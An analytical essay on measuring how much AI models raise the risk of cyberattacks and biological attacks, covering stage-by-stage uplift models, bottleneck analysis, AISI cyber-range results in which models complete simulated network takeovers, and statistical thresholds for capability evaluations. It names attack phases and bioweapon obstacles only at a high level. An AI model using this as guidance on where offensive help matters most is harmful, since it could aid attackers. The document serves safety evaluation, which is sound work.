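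A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, and a rule for calculating each one. The user enters a benchmark score, and the network updates the estimates for the stages, the number of attackers and the damage. Monte Carlo simulation then produces a range for the total. SaferAI ran each model for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

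SaferAI defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected chance that a single attempt succeeds from start to finish with AI, divided by the chance without it. With the AI of October 2025, it was above 1 in seven of the nine scenarios, all except data theft with bought passwords and state espionage. Total risk also rose in seven scenarios, but the two where it fell were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

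### Whether the gain was spread or concentrated

SaferAI divides the increase among its causes using Shapley attribution, a method for sharing a joint gain fairly. Starting from the baseline, the analyst switches the factors to their AI values one at a time and records how much each switch adds, then averages the results over every possible order. When the factors multiply and the analyst works with logarithms, the order makes no difference, and each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its uplift ratio. Two stages with ratios of 2 and 1.5, for example, account for 63% and 37% of the resulting threefold increase.

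Across the nine models, five tactics influenced the chance of success more than the rest: gaining access, running code, obtaining higher permissions, spreading to other machines and disrupting the victim's systems. The pattern varied by scenario, however. For example, gaining access was among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but its share of the influence was negative in others.

Only the ransomware scenario has a full set of published stage values. The table gives the most likely value for each stage, and its two AI columns use the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

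| Stage | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Obtaining higher permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Disrupting the victim's systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four easier stages together | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
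| End-to-end uplift | | 1.63 | 2.07 |

The gain is spread over several stages, as the compounding view predicts. With the AI of October 2025, running code accounts for 41% of the gain, gaining access for 20%, higher permissions for 17%, spreading for 16% and disruption for 6%. (These shares use the most likely values, while SaferAI's own attribution uses averages.) The whole attack has an uplift ratio of 1.63, although no single stage has a ratio above 1.22. In the last column, the largest ratio for a single stage is 1.28, and the ratio for the whole attack is above 2.

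This supports that view less strongly than a measurement would. The estimator considered the stages one after another, and a slight tendency to assume that AI helps would have produced the same pattern. If each of the five AI values were 5% too high, that error alone would create an apparent uplift of 1.28.

One simplification in the method works the other way, because it can leave out uplift. SaferAI saved effort by not asking for AI estimates at stages with a baseline of 85% or more, since each had little room to rise. The ransomware model has four such stages, and their baselines multiply to 59%, so together they could contribute an uplift ratio of up to 1.71. That is more than the 1.63 from the five stages SaferAI did examine. SaferAI also sets preparatory stages such as reconnaissance to 100% in this model. If AI improves the quality of that preparation, the benefit appears in the estimate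 only if the estimator raises the chance of success at later stages to account for it.

### What SaferAI assumes about dependence

SaferAI asks for the chance of completing each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before, so its cyber models do not assume that the stages are independent. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance of completing the whole pathway, if completing a stage means having completed all the earlier ones. The benchmark score captures some further dependence, because an AI system that is good enough to help with one stage is more likely to help with the next.

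The harder problem is whether the stage estimates are truly conditional on success at earlier stages. SaferAI's notes on the ransomware baseline account for some earlier successes, for example by assuming that an attacker who tries to spread through a network already has higher permissions. But they rely heavily on statistics about average small firms, such as how many use a particular defence. A firm whose outer defences have failed probably has weaker inner defences than the average firm. If so, the baseline of 6.4% is too low. The effect on uplift is less certain, but in the earlier pathway B example, stronger dependence raised the baseline and lowered the ratio. SaferAI also treats every stage as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who gets in quietly has the same chance at the next stage as one who leaves traces.

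Some tactics occur several times in one attack, as when an attacker has to spread from machine to machine, and a method that worked once will probably work again. SaferAI asks the estimator for a single probability that covers all the repetitions, and acknowledges that this makes the question harder to answer well.

### How errors spread through a product

Errors compound when every stage estimate is slightly too high, as in the ransomware example, but random errors partly offset one another. Suppose six parameters each have a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom. If the errors are independent and follow log-normal distributions (bell curves on a scale of multiples), the 90% interval for the product spans a factor of 10^√6, or about 280. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it spans a factor of a million. Correlation between estimation errors is separate from correlation between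 an attacker's successes, and a model can represent one well and the other badly. SaferAI draws all the values in a simulation run from the same estimator, so an estimator who is pessimistic throughout produces pessimistic runs. This does not correct for a bias that all the estimators share.

The same calculation shows that a better laboratory trial would remove only part of the uncertainty. For people with a bachelor's degree, Righetti's 90% intervals span a factor of 4 for how many there are, 40 for laboratory success, 7 for success outside the laboratory, 100 for the share who try and 4 for the chance of an epidemic. If these estimates are independent and log-normal, the yearly risk from this group is uncertain by a factor of about 680. A perfect trial that removed all the uncertainty about laboratory success would still leave a factor of about 215, mostly because of the share who try.

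Multiplying the central estimates for each stage can also give a misleading central estimate for the whole pathway. The most likely values for the ransomware attack with the AI of October 2025 multiply to 10.4%, but SaferAI's simulation has a most likely result of 1.6%, with a 90% interval from 0.4% to 15%. If the simulated figure includes the later stage of obtaining a payment, the comparable product is 3.5%, still about twice as high. The stage estimates have long tails on the low side; running code, for instance, has a most likely value of 61% but a 1 in 20 chance of being below 10%. A single low draw pulls the whole product down, and the other draws have limited room to offset it because none can exceed 100%.

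For quantities with no upper limit, such as deaths or damage, the long tail is on the high side. Righetti's headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are close to the middle of the simulated results. If those results are roughly log-normal, their averages are about four times as high, at around 8,000 and 58,000. The average is the right figure for comparing expected harm with the cost of safeguards.

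A change in an interval's width can look like a change in risk. A log-normal estimate of damage with a median of $1 million has an average of about $2.7 million if its 90% interval spans a factor of 100, but only $1.3 million if it spans a factor of ten. SaferAI believes this partly explains why AI appears to reduce the risk of espionage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Its reasoning also included the possibility that the AI tools of 2025 could hinder very skilled attackers.

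### Forecasting the end result directly

Instead of using a model, researchers can ask people to estimate the risk of the whole pathway directly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. For 2028, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

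| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the AI capabilities | With them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | Attack by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Survey, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |

The results describe different events, although they look similar. The survey covers every kind of actor, which should make its figures higher, but requires ten times as many deaths, which should make them lower. The assumed AI capabilities also differ. The sources are not independent either, because Righetti used survey answers to estimate several of the model's parameters and chose the five superforecasters from the survey's participants.

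A direct forecast can account for routes and correlations that a model leaves out, but nobody can see how the forecaster combined them. Two experts who both answer 1.5% may disagree about every stage. Righetti's review used a compromise in which participants filled in the six parameters, saw what these implied, and could then give a different final answer. Several did, although overall the model's results were close to their final judgements.

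Agreement between forecasters is not proof of accuracy either. In the later survey about the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues found that the range of outbreak forecasts narrowed notably after participants had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. The new evidence may have narrowed the range, but so may participants' wish not to stand out.

### Uses and limits

SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and a comparison in its own study shows why. In the ransomware scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability estimates were within 6% of the human specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. The specialists predicted much larger increases in total risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as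 large. Eight of the study's nine risk models have no human estimates of AI's effect, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

SaferAI considers the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. But comparisons also need to be checked against the intervals. In Righetti's central estimates, AI adds about seven times as much risk through people without a doctorate as through those with one, which suggests that safeguards should concentrate on novices. The conclusion would reverse if people without a doctorate were less than one-seventh as willing to try as Righetti assumes. For people with a bachelor's degree, Righetti's interval extends down to one-tenth of the central estimate.

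A developer therefore cannot use either model to distinguish an end-to-end uplift of 1.8 from one of 2.2, but can use it to find which assumption a decision depends on. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than those that use words such as "significantly", because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, its authors have to revise it. Cyberattacks are frequent enough for this check, although better defences could hide a real increase in attackers' abilities. For epidemics, years without an attack would be consistent with almost any estimate in the table above.

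## Finding the stage that decides

An evaluator who distrusts any estimate for the whole pathway can find the stage that stops most attempts and test the model there. This requires only a ranking of the stages, but if the ranking is wrong, the evaluator tests the wrong skill. Google DeepMind has published a method that ranks the stages of a cyberattack by cost, but specialists still disagree about which stage should rank first for biology.

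### Ranking the phases of a cyberattack by cost

Rodriguez and colleagues collect typical attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, design tests for those bottlenecks, and use the results to judge how much cheaper AI makes the attack. They compare their collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. To build the collection, they examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack that are common, cause serious damage and could benefit from AI.

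The researchers identified likely bottlenecks from the security firm Mandiant's incident records, then checked them with a survey. Ten offensive-security experts at Google each took two attacks from a list of 13 unusually damaging ones since 2010, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

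| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (the theft or damage itself) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The rule found 34 bottlenecks in 13 attacks, or two to three per attack, so these results do not support a version of the bottleneck view in which one stage decides everything. Cost was spread more evenly in the large data breaches than in the other attacks. One unusual case can also distort an average. Without SolarWinds, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%.

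Like a limit on uplift at single stages, the 10% rule depends on how finely an evaluator divides the attack. In an attack split into seven phases of equal effort, every phase is a bottleneck because each takes about 14% of the total, but with 20 equal stages each takes 5% and none qualifies. The ranking also holds for only one kind of attacker, because an amateur might be unable to complete a phase that takes a Google specialist two days.

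### What cost adds to a success rate

Some stages nearly always succeed in the end but take a long time. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of finding an unknown flaw in software, which can take an expert months. A patient and skilled group's probability of completing such a stage may already be close to 1, so a trial that recorded only completion would show an uplift ratio of about 1. But if AI cut the work from months to days, the same group could attack many more targets. A trial that also measured the time taken would detect that change.

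The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its phases, so small savings at many phases do not compound the way small gains in the probability of success do. Halving the cost of all seven phases only halves the cost of the attack. If a phase accounts for a share s of the total cost, making it free lets a fixed budget pay for at most 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many attacks. For weaponization, which accounts for 36%, the limit is 1.56 times. Savings do multiply with gains in the success rate, however. If an attack costs half as much and each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to work, the same budget yields three times as many successes.

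A cost measure can miss a stage that is cheap but usually fails, for example because it depends on nobody noticing. The survey is especially likely to miss such stages because the experts mostly priced attacks that had already worked. The sample leaves out groups that gave up or got caught, whose experience would reveal more about where attacks fail. An evaluator therefore needs both measures.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, each aimed at a skill needed for at least one bottleneck. The model solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and at developing malware (30%), and much worse at reconnaissance (11%) and at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). The researchers link avoiding detection mainly to installation and command and control, the two cheapest phases in the survey. They concluded that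 the model did not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is weak evidence about models from late 2026. The study also measured only success rates, and inferred from them where attackers might save time or money.

### Hands-on skill and organisation in biology

The historical case for a biological bottleneck comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies how new technologies affect security. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that expertise and organisation affect whether a weapons programme succeeds more than money, materials or published instructions do. She discusses the argument in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Much of the expertise is tacit knowledge that a team holds collectively. A programme can lose it when people leave, or never develop it because secrecy stops colleagues from learning from one another.

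The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. Righetti cites estimates that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of at least $500 million. By comparison, South Africa's state biological programme cost about $30 million and Iraq's about $80 million. Aum failed several times to make biological agents, then gave up and made the nerve gas sarin. Evidently it did not fail for lack of money. But poor laboratory skills, bad management and bad technical decisions could each explain the failure, and we cannot tell from one case which of them mattered. The cause matters for AI because a model can probably correct a bad decision more easily than a clumsy technique.

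*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, asks whether eight AI companies' tests address this kind of scepticism. It singles out "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments. Multiple-choice questions and written plans don't test this skill, or whether someone could get access to a well-equipped laboratory, which virologists describe as expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed.

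Ho and Berg nevertheless think that sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill. Virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is not physical at all, such as unwritten advice on why an experiment fails, which a model can put into words. On the Virology Capabilities Test, whose troubleshooting questions draw on such advice, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, cites the same test as a reason the reassurance from tacit knowledge is "crumbling". The result should change the mind of someone who thought that unwritten laboratory advice was the bottleneck, but not of someone who meant manual skill. Many people already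 have access to a laboratory, so infrastructure is a weaker barrier for them than for an outsider.

Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but also no good grounds for ruling it out. They point out that a model that does badly on written questions probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not add much.

### Anthropic's pilot with eight people

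Anthropic tried to observe the physical bottleneck directly in 2024. Eight people carried out laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but all the participants, including those without Claude, did surprisingly well on every task. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people have suggested, but stressed that the study was very small and the procedures fairly basic.

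The pilot is better evidence about the baseline than about AI, because a model can add little if nearly everyone succeeds without help. It is also weak evidence about longer pathways. Even if all eight people had passed a given task, a true pass rate as low as 69% would still be plausible (at 95% confidence), and at that rate only 15% of people would pass five independent tasks. In the Active Site trial, which used harder tasks, fewer than one in five people without AI completed molecular cloning. Novices can evidently learn some laboratory skills quickly but not others, so "tacit knowledge" is too broad a name for a bottleneck, and an evaluator should name the particular skill.

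### Layers instead of a single barrier

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed rejected the idea of a single decisive step and described layers of defence. Righetti still lists three obstacles for a small group: identifying a suitable virus (rated "hard"), obtaining materials without attracting attention ("medium"), and doing the laboratory work ("hard"). For the medium step, Righetti reports high agreement among experts and a moderate amount of evidence. For the two hard steps, which are the most likely bottlenecks, agreement is only medium and the evidence is limited.

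In Righetti's AI scenarios, a system that reached all three proposed capability thresholds would reduce these obstacles without removing them, turning the hard steps into medium ones and the medium step into an easy one. Righetti also notes that removing one layer matters less if the others are strong. Under the product rule, strong remaining layers reduce the number of extra successes but don't change the uplift ratio. Two experts could therefore agree on every stage probability and still disagree about whether help with one layer is important, because one is considering the ratio and the other the number of extra successes.

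Different people may also have different bottlenecks. Suppose 100 people attempt a pathway, and 10 of them have everything they need. Another 30 lack only laboratory skill, 30 lack only materials, and 30 lack only a workable plan. Supplying any one of the three missing things raises successes from 10 to 40, supplying two raises them to 70, and supplying all three raises them to 100. These gains add up, whereas the compounding view predicts that they multiply and the bottleneck view predicts that they depend on one stage. An evaluator would discover this only by recording what each person lacked.

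In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports nine reasons that experienced laboratory practitioners give for why biological weapons are rare. One is difficulty, but another is that they are bad weapons, so few people with a choice would want them. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of past attacks how hard the technical stages are.

### How a bottleneck moves

Once AI or anything else makes the hardest stage easier, another stage limits success. This shift is gradual in pathway A, the earlier example with four stages at 90% and one at 5%. The table shows how many extra successes per 1,000 attempts would be expected from perfect help at different stages, as the hard stage becomes easier.

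| Chance of success at the hard stage | Whole pathway | Gain from perfecting the hard stage | Gain from perfecting one easy stage | Gain from perfecting all four easy stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 623 | 4 | 17 |
| 20% | 13.1% | 525 | 15 | 69 |
| 50% | 32.8% | 328 | 36 | 172 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 66 | 66 | 310 |
| 95% | 62.3% | 33 | 69 | 327 |

At the start, perfect help with an easy stage adds 3.6 successes. When the hard stage succeeds half the time, the same help adds ten times as many. Once the hard stage's success rate passes about 66%, the four easy stages together matter more than it does, although it is still by far the hardest single stage. Above 90%, it becomes the easiest stage.

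The order in which improvements arrive doesn't change the final total, but it can affect how much of the increase is attributed to each model. Suppose one model raises the success rate at the easy stages to 100%, and a later one raises the rate at the hard stage from 5% to 50%. The first adds 17 successes per 1,000 attempts and the second adds 450. In the opposite order, the hard-stage model would add 295 and the easy-stage model 172. A developer who assesses each new model only against the tools already available could therefore reasonably approve the first model because it adds only 17 successes, then find that it has raised the second model's contribution from 295 to 450.

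Bottlenecks also move when they are measured by cost. If AI made weaponization free, the other phases would each make up a larger share of the remaining cost. Using the averages in the Google DeepMind survey, exploitation's share would rise from 10% to 15% and delivery's from 8% to 13%. Delivery would then count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule, even though it had become no harder or more expensive, and tests designed around the old list of bottlenecks would cover it too little.

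### Where AI models stop in simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI systems can practise attacks. Evaluators can use one to watch a model work through a long pathway and record where it stops. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, in which the attacker must take over a small company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range's 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones, which show how far a failed attempt got.

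Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* covered a much harder range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for the Astra models.

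| Reported | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
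| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 uninterrupted runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs |

In the April results, Mythos Preview's three successful runs account for 96 completed steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If all steps had been equally hard, with a 30% chance of finishing all 32, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The later stopping point suggests that some steps in the second half were harder than the rest, but with only seven failed runs, it could also be due to chance.

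The stopping point also depends on the token budget (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes as it works). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model that is stuck on a step after 10 million tokens may get past it with more, and a determined attacker can pay for them.

Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, shows how easily an evaluator can misidentify a bottleneck. The first version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Given the target, though, an evaluator might naturally have blamed a lack of industrial knowledge.

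AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range to stay challenging as models improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a company network with three separate security domains, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra devised their own techniques and built or repaired tools during their attacks. They had identical success rates, but the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A comparison of success rates alone would therefore show no improvement, even though the same money buys about 2.5 times as many successful attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra.

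The test left out at least two stages that could stop a real attacker. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The results are therefore closer to the chance that an attacker already inside the network passes each stage than to the chance of completing the whole pathway. AISI plans to test later versions from both outside and inside the network. Zero Energy also had no human defenders, and its operators had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that a model could evade a capable security team. If detection is now the bottleneck for attacks on well-run organisations, a range without defenders cannot measure how close models are to evading it.

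A second evaluator found a gap between separate tasks and complete attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, but averaged a 59% success rate on scenarios that require a chain of actions. The two measures differ, because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 27% on the same scenarios. In a separate test on real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge at the highest of four difficulty levels, not even the model that always finished Zero Energy.

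These tests measure how far a model gets alone, not how much it helps a person. Solo performance matters most for pathways where the model can replace the attacker. A human could get further than the model alone by helping it past the step where it usually stops.

### Checking a claimed bottleneck

The most direct way to check whether a stage is the bottleneck is to run a trial in which one group attempts the whole pathway and another is given a finished, correct result for that stage. If pathway A's hard stage is the real bottleneck, completion should rise from 3.3% to 66%, and about ten people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Removing one of its easy stages in the same way would raise completion only to 3.6%. In pathway B, where all five stages are equally hard, removing any one of them would double completion from 3.1% to 6.3%, and detecting that would take about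 700 people per group. A small trial can therefore confirm a severe bottleneck, but it can't rule out a modest one. If handing over a real result would be dangerous, the evaluator can use a harmless stand-in.

Evaluators should also find out why attempts fail at the stage, because the cause determines what AI would have to do. Better advice can fix a wrong decision, but it may not make up for a missing machine or get someone past an alert guard. Cooling Tower and the laboratory notebooks from Active Site both showed that the cause of failure was not where the headline result suggested.

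Another check is to vary the actor and the resources. If the stage stops a novice but not a trained biologist, or stops a model at one budget but not at ten times that budget, the safety argument holds only for the novice or the smaller budget. The evaluator should then look for ways around the stage, such as buying a result, recruiting someone who has the skill or choosing a different target. A model that helps with any of these can help an actor get around the stage even if it scores zero on a test of the stage itself.

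Finally, a developer who relies on a bottleneck should decide in advance what evidence would show that the bottleneck is gone, and how often to look for it. A capability can become widely available quickly. On The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. Forecasts are a poor substitute for retesting. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used the test.

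## Turning a tolerated increase into test thresholds

After listing a pathway's stages and looking for its bottleneck, an evaluator still needs a threshold for the test results. Suppose a developer tolerates an end-to-end uplift of up to 2.8, a limit Anthropic has used in its biological evaluations. The uplift the developer can accept at a single stage then depends on how many stages the model might help with and how many of those the evaluator tests.

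### Dividing the allowance between stages

On the compounding view, the model may help at every stage, so the uplift ratios for all the stages must multiply to no more than 2.8. If a pathway has eight stages and each gets an equal share, the limit per stage is the eighth root:

⁸√2.8 ≈ 1.14

The exact figure is nearer 1.137, and rounding it up to 1.14 would let the product reach 2.85. The completion rate at a stage may therefore rise from 50% without AI to about 57%, or from 5% to 5.7%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting these increases takes about 820 people per group for the first and 17,000 for the second. The limit per stage would be 1.23 with five stages and 1.05 with 20, so a longer list needs more tests, and each test has to be more precise.

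Equal shares also rule out some models the developer would accept. A model that doubles the success rate at one stage and does nothing for the other seven has an end-to-end uplift of 2, but exceeds that stage's limit. An evaluator with results for all eight stages can avoid this by multiplying the conditional ratios and comparing the product with 2.8.

Separate limits are still useful if different teams test different stages or if the results arrive months apart. If an easy stage's share exceeds its headroom, the evaluator can give the excess to a stage with more headroom.

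### False alarms and missed effects

Suppose each of the eight tests has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that a model helps when it doesn't. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for such a model is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A developer who added safeguards after any positive result would restrict about a third of harmless models.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the eight has a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. This returns the overall rate to roughly 5%, but a trial that had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size now has a 53% chance. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 63% more participants.

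Requiring a positive result at every stage has the opposite problem, because it can miss real uplift. If a model helps at all eight stages, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the help, all eight tests will be positive only 17% of the time.

The evaluator can also repeat each positive test on new participants and act only if the second result is positive too. With eight stages, the chance of a false alarm falls from 34% to 2%, while the chance of detecting real help at a given stage falls from 80% to 64%. The loss is smaller if the first test is cheap and very sensitive, because a false alarm then only requires the developer to run another test.

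*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* applies a complete decision rule of this kind to a model before its release. Amazon led the study, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without the model. Specialists rated each plan as a whole and stage by stage, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Uplift counts as material if any rating differs significantly between the groups after a Bonferroni correction and the difference is at least 10% of the rating scale. The result must hold both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds when retested.

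The 10% minimum keeps the developer from reacting to real but trivial differences, but it also lets small gains accumulate. If the model raised the rated chance of success from 50% to 59% at each of eight stages, no stage would reach the ten-point minimum, yet the product of the eight chances would rise from 0.4% to 1.5%, a ratio of 3.8. A rating of the whole plan would also fall short of the minimum, because it would rise by only about one percentage point. In general, a 2.8-fold increase is less than ten points whenever the baseline is below 5.6%. The biological plans written with the model's help had an average rated chance of delivering the weapon of only 7%, taking the lowest of the panel averages. Even if the baseline had been 2.5%, an uplift of 2.8, the 4.5-point increase would not have counted as material.

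### Error in the product

The evaluator can multiply the eight estimates and compare the product with 2.8 instead of judging each stage separately, but the product then includes the error in all eight. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard error of 0.2, which is what a test with about 50 people per group would give if half of them completed the stage. If one stage has an estimated ratio of 1, its 95% interval is 0.68 to 1.48. For the product of eight independent estimates, the standard error of the logarithm is 0.2 × √8, or 0.57. If the product is also estimated at 1, its 95% interval is about 0.33 to 3.0, so the evaluator cannot rule out an increase of 2.8 times even though the best estimate is no overall uplift.

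The result is close enough that the choice of interval matters. An evaluator who only wants to know whether uplift is too high could use a one-sided 95% limit, which would be 2.5 and so rule out 2.8. The evaluator should choose the type of interval before seeing any results.

An estimate of exactly 1 is also lucky. Even if the model gives no help, about half of the estimates will be above 1, and the upper end of the two-sided interval will exceed 2.8 in 56% of evaluations. Testing about 120 people per group at each stage, instead of 50, would give a harmless model an 80% chance of passing. Showing with the same confidence that the ratio at a single stage is below 1.14 would take about 950 people per group, and the evaluator would have to do this eight times. Someone who accepts the compounding view should therefore set the limit on the product of the stage ratios wherever possible.

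### Testing only the bottleneck

On the bottleneck view, the hardest stage can use the whole allowance. In pathway A, which has four stages with a 90% success rate and one with 5%, the hard stage's rate is allowed to rise to 14%. A trial needs only about 160 people per group to detect a rise that large, and testing a single stage avoids the problem of multiple tests.

The test does not measure any help with the other stages. If the hard stage reached its limit of 14% and the model also made success at the four easy stages certain, end-to-end uplift would be 4.3. The error can be larger when the difficulty is more evenly spread across stages. In the earlier six-stage example, a ratio of 1.3 at every stage gave an end-to-end uplift of 4.8.

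A limit of 2.8 may also be impossible to exceed at the stage under test. In pathway B, all five stages have a 50% success rate, so no stage can have an uplift ratio above 2. An evaluator who tested one of these stages against a limit of 2.8 would approve every model.

### Assuming that the model solves every untested stage

The two views can be combined in a single rule. The evaluator tests the hardest stage and assumes that everyone with the model completes all the others. The chance of completing the whole pathway is then simply the success rate at the tested stage, which must not exceed 2.8 times the original baseline for the whole pathway. As a limit on the uplift ratio, this is

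limit at the tested stage = 2.8 × the product of the baselines at the untested stages

For pathway A, the limit is 2.8 × 0.9⁴, or 1.84, so the hard stage may rise from 5% to about 9.2%. The table compares this with the other two rules.

| Rule for pathway A | Limit at the hard stage | Uplift ratio there | End-to-end uplift if the easy stages also become certain | People per group to detect a rise to the limit |
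|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for five stages | 6.1% | 1.23 | 1.87 | 6,300 |
| Untested stages assumed solved | 9.2% | 1.84 | 2.80 | 590 |
| Whole allowance for the hard stage | 14% | 2.80 | 4.27 | 160 |

Splitting the allowance equally wastes part of it because the easy stages have too little headroom to use their full shares. The combined rule gives each easy stage the most it can use and leaves the rest for the hard stage.

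The upper limit holds even if the stages are correlated. Nobody can finish without passing the tested stage, so the share of attempters who finish can't exceed the share of all attempters who can pass that stage. The evaluator can therefore measure the stage on a fresh group, giving everyone a harmless version of what the earlier stages would have produced. Correlation does affect the baseline for the whole pathway, which would be 5% if everyone who passes the hard stage also passes the easy ones. The limit would then be 14% instead of 9.2%. Assuming independence is the more cautious choice unless passing one stage makes passing another less likely.

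The rule also remains valid when later models get better at the easy stages, because it already assumes that models have solved those stages. A developer who approves a model under this rule doesn't have to reconsider when the next one makes preparation easier, as long as the original baseline stays in use. But the rule fails if AI opens a way around the tested stage, so the evaluator has to check that the stage is still necessary.

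### Where the combined rule is too strict

If the baselines at the untested stages multiply to less than 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 36%, the limit falls below 1 and even a model that gives no uplift fails. In pathway B, the other four stages multiply to 6%, so a model would pass only if it lowered the success rate at the tested stage from 50% to 9%. The evaluator would have to test at least four of the five stages to use the rule there, and the increases at those four could multiply to no more than 1.4, or about 1.09 each.

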